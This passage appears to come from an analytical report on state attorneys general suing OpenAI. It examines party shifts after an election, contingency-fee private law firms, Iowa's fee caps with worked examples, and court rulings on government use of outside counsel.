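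When the attorneys general in a group all belong to one party, the defendant can also argue that they are acting for political reasons. In March 2016, Democratic attorneys general held a news conference on climate change in New York with former vice president Al Gore. Exxon cited it in a lawsuit accusing the attorneys general of New York and Massachusetts of investigating the company for political reasons. A federal judge dismissed Exxon's case in 2018 because the evidence of bad faith was too weak. If OpenAI tried a similar argument, the states could point to Mayes and to the later suits by California and Oregon.

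Party makeup is likely to matter more in settlement talks, because seven Republican attorneys general and one Democrat can't offer OpenAI an end to nearly all the state cases and investigations. From January, roughly seven in ten Americans will live in a state with a Democratic attorney general, according to NPR. To make that offer, the October plaintiffs would probably have to combine with the New York-led coalition, much as the states that had sued Meta in their own courts joined the larger settlement.

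Swain Wood, a WilmerHale partner who once worked for a Democratic attorney general in North Carolina, told NPR that he expected the election to "increase bipartisan coalitions, particularly on economic issues", and cited the tobacco and opioid settlements. Wood advises companies that face attorneys general, so he knows such negotiations well, but his firm also stands to gain business if clients expect more investigations.

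### What happens when Iowa and Kansas change hands

When the new attorneys general take office in January, the eight states that sued in October will have five Republicans and three Democrats in the office. The office will also change parties in Texas, so the 12 states known to have sued OpenAI will be split six to six.

The state is the plaintiff in each case, so the suits in Iowa and Kansas will continue unless the new officials settle or drop them. EconoTimes' *Democrats Win Five GOP-Leaning Attorney General Offices, Shifting Legal Power* (2026) reports that incoming Democratic attorneys general have outlined reviews of the cases they will inherit. By early December, the press had not reported what Willems or Mann would do about OpenAI.

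Willems has good reason to keep Iowa's case. He campaigned on consumer protection, corporate accountability and protecting older Iowans, and the petition emphasizes harm to older residents. He might still drop the separate count on testing AI agents, which reflects Bird's own interest in the Hugging Face incident.

Mann is harder to predict. He has said that an attorney general should enforce the law and stay out of partisan politics (Chilson, 2026, *Races for Kansas attorney general, secretary of state still undecided*). That could lead him to continue a case with support in both parties, or to be sceptical of one that Kobach began three weeks before an election.

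The antitrust case against Microsoft suggests that an attorney general's party may not predict whether a state keeps litigating when others settle. In November 2001, nine states accepted the company's settlement with the Justice Department, while nine others and the District of Columbia continued the case. Each group of nine states had two Republican attorneys general. The states that continued included Kansas, which had a Republican attorney general, and Iowa and West Virginia, which had Democrats.

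## The private law firms behind state suits

PYMNTS, a news site about payments and technology, has reported that at least six states hired outside law firms to sue technology companies. The six are probably those named in Bloomberg Government's *States Turn to Outside Firms to Generate Big Privacy Settlements* (2025): Arkansas, Kentucky, Minnesota, Nebraska, Texas and Utah. The only evidence for this is that the numbers match. The figure does not refer to six of the eight states that sued OpenAI in October, since only two of those, Arkansas and Nebraska, are on Bloomberg Government's list.

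Other states had hired firms too. Arizona used a Phoenix firm, Gallagher & Kennedy, in the location-tracking case that Google settled for $85 million in 2022.

The practice grew quickly in the 1990s, when states sued the cigarette makers, and the fees soon caused a political argument. In December 1998, arbitrators awarded about $8.2 billion to the private lawyers for Florida, Mississippi and Texas. In Kansas, Attorney General Carla Stovall picked her former law partners for the state's tobacco case, and they earned about $27 million.

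Firms have since moved into privacy and children's safety, where states have passed new laws. Arkansas, Kentucky and Nebraska have hired Nachawati Law Group and Wade Kilpela Slade to sue Temu, a Chinese shopping app. The three states filed separately, so two of the states that sued OpenAI in October had already shared lawyers in parallel suits.

### Who represents the states against OpenAI

The most direct evidence comes from Iowa, where the chief deputy attorney general, Steven Blankinship, asked on April 29, 2026, for permission to hire Kibler Fowler & Cave, a Los Angeles litigation firm, to investigate OpenAI and possibly sue it. He made the request in a letter, *Retention of Special Counsel* (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026), to the state's Executive Council. The council, made up of the governor and four other statewide elected officials, decides whether the attorney general may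 hire private lawyers.

Blankinship wrote that no court had yet reached a judgment on claims of this kind and that a case would take a lot of time and labour. He expected expert reports, disputes over access to documents, and many depositions, which are interviews of witnesses under oath. He also expected "complex antitrust questions", although the case Iowa eventually brought is about consumer protection. He recommended the firm for its trial and appeal experience in state and federal courts.

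The letter proposed a contingency fee, which Blankinship called cost-effective and in the public interest. He also wrote that a procurement process, in which other firms could have competed for the work, was "not feasible under these unique circumstances", but he did not explain what made them unique.

Bird's office was therefore preparing for a possible lawsuit more than five months before it filed one. It asked for the firm a month before Florida sued, six weeks before New York's subpoena and nearly three months before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident. None of those events could have prompted Iowa to look for outside lawyers, though they may have influenced the case it brought.

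The letter is only a request, so it does not prove that the council agreed or that the firm signed a contract. Approval seems likely, because Iowa sued and Bernard and Hendrix found that Iowa shares its counsel with the other seven states. They did not name the counsel. Kibler Fowler & Cave is the obvious candidate, but the eight states may equally have hired a different firm or several firms together. Lawyers have to sign the complaints they file, so the signature pages of the eight complaints should show which firms took part.

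On the day Florida sued, Keller Postman (2026) announced that it was the state's outside counsel. The Chicago firm specializes in mass actions and represented Texas in a facial-recognition case that Meta settled for $1.4 billion. Its announcement gave no fee terms. If Kibler Fowler & Cave does represent the October plaintiffs, at least two unrelated firms have built state cases against OpenAI. The overlap between Florida's complaint and the later ones would then be more likely to come from public evidence, or from copying, than from a common author.

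### Who decides and who pays

Under a typical contingency contract, the firm pays for expert witnesses, document storage and other costs during the case. If the state wins or settles, the firm gets those costs back and takes its fee. If the state loses, the firm is usually not reimbursed.

The attorney general remains the client and decides whether to sue, what to ask for and whether to settle. But the firm's lawyers may know the evidence much better than the state's own staff, which makes the firm's advice hard to overrule. States that manage these contracts well address this by assigning one of their own senior lawyers to follow the case closely.

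The changes of office in Iowa and Kansas will test whether the states or their private law firms control the suits. A client can dismiss its lawyers at any time, so Nate Willems could replace whatever firm Iowa has hired. But a firm dismissed partway through a contingency case can normally claim the reasonable value of its work from any later recovery. A new firm would have to accept that this claim might reduce its own fee, or the state would have to pay more.

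Many states limit what a firm can earn. Iowa Code chapter 23B uses a sliding scale, which Florida and Arizona had adopted before it. The highest permitted percentage falls as the recovery grows, and the total fee cannot exceed $50 million, not counting costs. If Iowa recovered $100 million from OpenAI, the scale would work like this:

| Part of the recovery | Highest rate | Highest fee |
|---|---:|---:|
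| First $10 million | 25% | $2.5 million |
| $10 million to $15 million | 20% | $1 million |
| $15 million to $20 million | 15% | $750,000 |
| $20 million to $25 million | 10% | $500,000 |
| Above $25 million | 5% | $3.75 million |
| Whole $100 million | 8.5% | $8.5 million |

The fee would reach the $50 million limit at a recovery of $930 million. Above that, every further dollar would go to the state.

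A contract can set a fee below these maximums. It must also specify which money the fee is based on. Some states do not let a firm take a percentage of civil penalties, which are much of what the attorneys general want from OpenAI. A settlement can often avoid this problem because the two sides choose what to call the payment.

Iowa's rule on repeated statements gives its lawyers another reason to prefer a settlement. In the earlier example of five misleading statements, the state's maximum penalty was $200,000. A quarter of that is $50,000, which would pay for little more than a few weeks of one experienced lawyer's time.

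### What firms have earned

Edelson, an Illinois firm, helped the District of Columbia reach a $9.5 million settlement with Google in 2022 and received $1.9 million. That is 20 per cent, the usual rate in the Edelson contracts that Bloomberg Law obtained through records requests.

Norton Rose Fulbright could earn up to $371 million for helping Texas reach a settlement of about $1.38 billion with Google in 2025, or about 27 per cent of the settlement. Hudson Cook's *State Watch Consumer Protection Enforcement Update* gives the exact sum as $1.375 billion for what is evidently the same agreement, though it does not name Google.

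The private lawyers in Arizona's $85 million settlement with Google received $7.75 million, the maximum under the sliding scale. The table compares the three fees with what Iowa's limits would have allowed on the same recoveries.

| Settlement with Google | Recovery | Firm's fee | Share | Maximum under Iowa's limits |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| District of Columbia | $9.5 million | $1.9 million | 20% | $2.4 million |
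| Arizona | $85 million | $7.75 million | 9% | $7.75 million |
| Texas | $1.38 billion | Up to $371 million | Up to 27% | $50 million |

Iowa's law therefore allows firms generous fees in small cases but strictly limits them in very large ones. Norton Rose Fulbright could earn more than seven times what Iowa's law would allow.

Terms also vary within a state. *Private Law Firms Are Quietly Powering State Privacy Enforcement*, by Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz, a law firm that advises companies, describes a Texas formula that pays the lesser of 11 per cent of a settlement and four times the state's base rate. Eleven per cent of the Google settlement would be about $152 million, well under half of Norton Rose Fulbright's possible fee, so Texas cannot have used that formula in every contract.

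A sliding scale protects the public from enormous fees, but it can give the firm a reason to settle too early. Suppose OpenAI offered Iowa $25 million, and a trial would bring either $100 million or nothing. At the maximum rates, the firm would earn $4.75 million from the settlement and $8.5 million from a win at trial, so it would expect to earn more from a trial only if the chance of winning were above 56 per cent.

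Iowa would keep $20.25 million of the settlement, or $91.5 million after a win, so it would expect to gain from a trial if its chance of winning were above 22 per cent. If that chance were 40 per cent, the state would do better on average by going to trial, but its lawyers would do better by settling, even before counting the trial costs they would have to pay. An attorney general who relied entirely on the firm's advice about the offer could give up a great deal of the state's money.

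### The case for hiring a firm

Nebraska Attorney General Mike Hilgers has made a practical argument for hiring private firms. He told Bloomberg Government that his whole office would fit into a corner of one floor of the Texas or California attorney general's office. Some of those states have hundreds of lawyers, while his consumer team has "on any given day, six or seven". A single case against OpenAI could occupy all of them for years, leaving nobody to pursue roofing scams or dishonest car dealers.

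Hilgers could ask the legislature for money to pay a firm by the hour, but if Nebraska lost, taxpayers would have spent millions and recovered nothing. He said small states are more likely to choose contingency contracts because they "do not want to put general taxpayers' dollars at risk". The contracts also let a state hire lawyers it could not otherwise afford. Susman Godfrey, one of the country's best-known trial firms, helped Nebraska sue General Motors in July 2025 over the sale of drivers' data.

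This argument is strong for a state of two million people facing a company with OpenAI's resources. It is weaker for Texas, which has a large attorney general's office but still hired Keller Postman to sue Meta and Norton Rose Fulbright to sue Google. Texas may have wanted specialists or wanted to shift the risk of losing to the firms.

States can also gain expertise by working together. PYMNTS's *States Team on Privacy Enforcement as Federal Action Stalls* (2025) describes a consortium that regulators from seven states formed in April 2025 to share specialists and coordinate their cases. Minnesota and New Hampshire joined later. None of the eight states that sued OpenAI in October is a member. Minnesota also hired Edelson for its case against TikTok, so a state that shares specialists with others may still want a private firm for a large lawsuit.

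### Firms that bring cases to attorneys general

Douglas Gansler, a former attorney general of Maryland, said that law firms "always shop cases to the AGs". They develop a theory against a company or an industry and present it to attorneys general, often at conferences where state lawyers meet. Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz also said that firms build many of these cases before any regulator gets involved. Gansler now defends companies against attorneys general, as Frankfurt Kurnit sometimes does, so both have a reason to portray the cases as the work of plaintiffs' lawyers. Gansler's account is still credible because he was one of the officials firms were trying to persuade.

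A case is no worse for having been suggested by a private lawyer. Whistleblowers and journalists also bring evidence to attorneys general. The more serious problem is that a firm working for a percentage will look for a rich defendant and a statute with high penalties, so it has little reason to pitch a case against a small company that has ruined a few hundred families. If attorneys general rely heavily on pitches, the cases they bring will partly reflect what is profitable for the firms.

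Iowa's letter does not show who first proposed a case against OpenAI. Bird's office may have chosen to sue and then looked for lawyers, or the firm may have brought the plan to the office. The decision to skip competitive bidding would make sense either way, but especially if one firm had already done the research.

Companies have started to investigate such relationships. After Oregon sued the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, the company sued the state's attorney general in July 2025 for records about his use of plaintiffs' lawyers and accused his office of "regulation-by-ambush". OpenAI could make similar requests in all eight states. Emails showing that a firm wrote the accusations before anyone in the state's office looked at the evidence would embarrass the state, though they would not prove that ChatGPT was safe.

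### Money and changes in conduct

A law firm that is paid a percentage of the money a state recovers earns nothing directly from an order to improve parental controls. Marc Zwillinger, a lawyer who has defended technology companies against states, finds this most troubling in consumer-protection cases, where officials are supposed to decide what to pursue based on the public interest. Critics can point to Texas's settlement with Google, in which the company agreed to pay more than a billion dollars without having to change its business practices.

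But the settlement could have had that form even if Texas had used only its own lawyers. Google had already changed some of the products at issue by 2025, and attorneys general also like to announce large sums. Critics would need to compare similar cases with and without private firms to show that the fee caused the result, but they have mostly offered examples.

States that hire a contingency firm can evidently still reach a settlement with serious reforms. Motley Rice, a large plaintiffs' firm, has represented states suing Meta. Nearly all the states that sued Meta accepted the August settlement, which sets detailed limits on how teenagers use Facebook and Instagram.

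The OpenAI suits also ask for more than money. Arkansas wants to halt tests of the company's most advanced models. That request will not directly earn the state's lawyers a fee, but it may raise their fee indirectly, since a company might pay a great deal to have it dropped. If the states settle, their priorities will become clearer from whether they give up parts of the injunction for a larger payment.

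Frankfurt Kurnit argued that hiring a private firm changes how a state behaves from the start. In its experience, regulators working alone tend to negotiate quietly and may not file a complaint until they have agreed on a settlement, while private firms sue early and in public. The October suits partly fit that pattern, since the states filed them four months after New York's subpoena and without any announced attempt to settle, but six of the eight had warned Altman in August that they intended to act.

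### Public power in private hands

John Gray, who once led the privacy team in Arizona's attorney general's office, told Bloomberg Government that people should always ask whether private firms are using the state's power to pressure companies into settling when they may have done nothing wrong. His concern is partly that a state has powers an ordinary plaintiff lacks. An attorney general can demand documents before suing, seek penalties without proving anyone's loss, and damage a company's reputation with the authority of public office. In return, the public expects the attorney general to drop a weak case, but a firm that has spent $5 million on it has a strong reason to continue.

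The federal government avoids such contracts because of this concern. President George W. Bush issued an executive order in 2007 telling agencies not to pay private lawyers contingency fees, and Frankfurt Kurnit noted that the Federal Trade Commission cannot use them. But federal agencies have far larger legal staffs than Nebraska or Idaho, so the rule is easier for them to follow.

A firm may also have other clients with an interest in the same dispute. Keller Postman represents individuals as well as states, and if it had other clients with claims against OpenAI, a finding for Florida could help them. That is not necessarily improper, since Florida would benefit from the same finding. But Florida would want to know about such clients before letting the firm advise it on whether to settle without a finding.

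### What courts have allowed

The leading decision is the California Supreme Court's *County of Santa Clara v. Superior Court* (2010). California counties and cities had sued lead paint makers under public nuisance law and hired private firms on contingency fees. The companies asked the court to forbid the fees, arguing that lawyers acting for the government should be neutral and that these lawyers had a financial stake in winning.

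They relied on *People ex rel. Clancy v. Superior Court*, a 1985 decision of the same court. The city of Corona had hired a private lawyer to close an adult bookstore and agreed to pay him $60 an hour if it won and $30 if it lost. The court removed him from the case. It held that a lawyer using the government's power to shut down a business and restrict the sale of books had to be as neutral as a prosecutor.

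In *Santa Clara* the court narrowed that rule. The companies had stopped selling lead paint decades earlier, so the suit did not threaten to close a business or limit anyone's speech. The court allowed the contingency fees on condition that neutral government lawyers really controlled the case. The contracts had to provide that:

- government lawyers kept complete control of the case and could veto any decision by the private lawyers
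- a senior government lawyer was personally involved in supervising it
- only the government's lawyers could decide whether to settle
- the companies could contact those lawyers directly, without going through the private firms

The last condition lets a company make an offer to a public official who has no share in the proceeds, which partly solves the problem of a law firm that wants to settle at the wrong time.

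OpenAI could argue that its case is closer to the bookstore's. The states want to restrict a product it sells now, some of their requests would affect what a chatbot may say, and Arkansas wants to stop OpenAI from testing its best models. A judge who accepted the comparison might look very closely at who was running the case. But the lawyer in Corona appears to have had little supervision, and OpenAI would have trouble getting a firm removed if the attorney general's own staff made the important decisions.

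*Santa Clara* does not bind courts outside California, and the law in each of the eight states depends on its own statutes and decisions. Iowa and Arizona both have statutes on contingency contracts. Iowa's allows them within the limits of chapter 23B, so OpenAI would have to argue that the office had violated it, for instance by skipping the bidding without a good reason.

In *State ex rel. Discover Financial Services v. Nibert* (2013), West Virginia's highest court refused to remove private lawyers who had helped an earlier attorney general sue several credit-card companies. The companies had asked for the removal, but the court held that he had the power to appoint the lawyers. Those suits were in Mason County, where West Virginia has now sued OpenAI.

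A federal decision supports such contracts in penalty cases as well. In *American Bankers Management v. Heryford* (2018), the district attorney of Trinity County, California, had hired private firms on contingency to seek civil penalties from a company under a consumer law. The company argued that this denied it due process, the constitutional right to a fair procedure. The Ninth Circuit disagreed, comparing the arrangement to the long tradition of laws that let private people sue for the government and keep part of the penalty. State judges in Arizona, Idaho and Montana do not have to follow the Ninth Circuit, but they are likely to give its view some weight.

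Some courts have been stricter. In *Meredith v. Ieyoub* (1997), the Louisiana Supreme Court held that the attorney general could not agree to contingency fees without the legislature's permission, because the money recovered belonged to the state and only the legislature could decide how to spend it. OpenAI would have the best chance with that argument in a state where neither the legislature nor the highest court has approved contingency-fee contracts.

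Even a successful challenge would normally remove only the firm, and the state's case would continue. But if one firm represents all eight states, OpenAI could use a decision against it in Topeka as a model for similar motions in the other seven. Replacing the lawyers who know the evidence best could delay a small office's case by a year or more.

### How a shared firm makes eight suits affordable

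Most of the work in these cases is common to all of them. Lawyers have to trace what OpenAI's staff knew, study how the models behave and find experts who can explain both. Much less of it depends on a particular state's statute or court rules, such as Idaho's.

Suppose, using invented figures, that the common work costs $20 million and the work particular to each state costs $2 million. Eight firms that shared nothing would spend $176 million, or $22 million per state. One firm working for all eight states would spend $36 million, or $4.5 million per state.

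The fee limits make the difference matter more. If Idaho had Iowa's sliding scale and sued alone with its own firm, it would have to recover $370 million for the maximum fee to cover $22 million of work. Few firms would take that risk for a state of two million people. With shared lawyers and the same scale everywhere, recoveries of $25 million in each of the eight states would allow total fees of $38 million, slightly more than the firm had spent. The firm would want a larger profit from a risky case, but it could hope to make one if the states recovered an amount that OpenAI might plausibly pay.

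The states could also have shared the cost in a joint action, which would have been even cheaper because one court means fewer hearings and one set of motions. The firm could still have had the same eight contracts, with a separate fee from each state's share of the recovery. Sharing a firm therefore explains how small offices could afford separate suits, but not, by itself, why they preferred them.

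The firm may have preferred separate suits. Separate trials do not improve any one state's odds, but they make it much less likely that a firm with a share in all eight cases will earn nothing, which matters a great deal to lawyers who pay their own costs. No evidence shows that the firm's financial interest influenced the states. Still, lawyers who advise an attorney general on where to sue should not have a much larger stake in the decision than the state does.

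Private lawyers also give small states an alternative to joining a coalition in which, for example, Nebraska would depend on much larger offices that usually lead, such as California's and New York's. With a private firm, Hilgers can draw on similar resources and remain the client. This is the most convincing way outside counsel could have encouraged the states to sue alone. It also fits the Temu cases, in which Arkansas and Nebraska shared firms but kept separate lawsuits.

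California shows that a state can want its own case for reasons unrelated to a private firm. Its attorney general has one of the largest legal staffs in the country and still sued OpenAI alone. Florida had a different firm and also sued in its own court. On the other hand, Iowa asked for its firm before California or Florida had sued and before New York's coalition had sent its subpoena, so it was considering a case with private lawyers before it could have known how the coalition's investigation would go.

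Sharing a firm will be harder when the cases approach a settlement. Most states' ethics rules bar a lawyer from settling several clients' claims as a package unless each client agrees in writing after learning what the others will get. If OpenAI offered one sum to all eight states and the firm recommended a split that favoured Arizona over Idaho, it would have to justify that split to Idaho. The firm also could not give up Arkansas's demand to halt testing in return for more money for everyone unless Griffin agreed.
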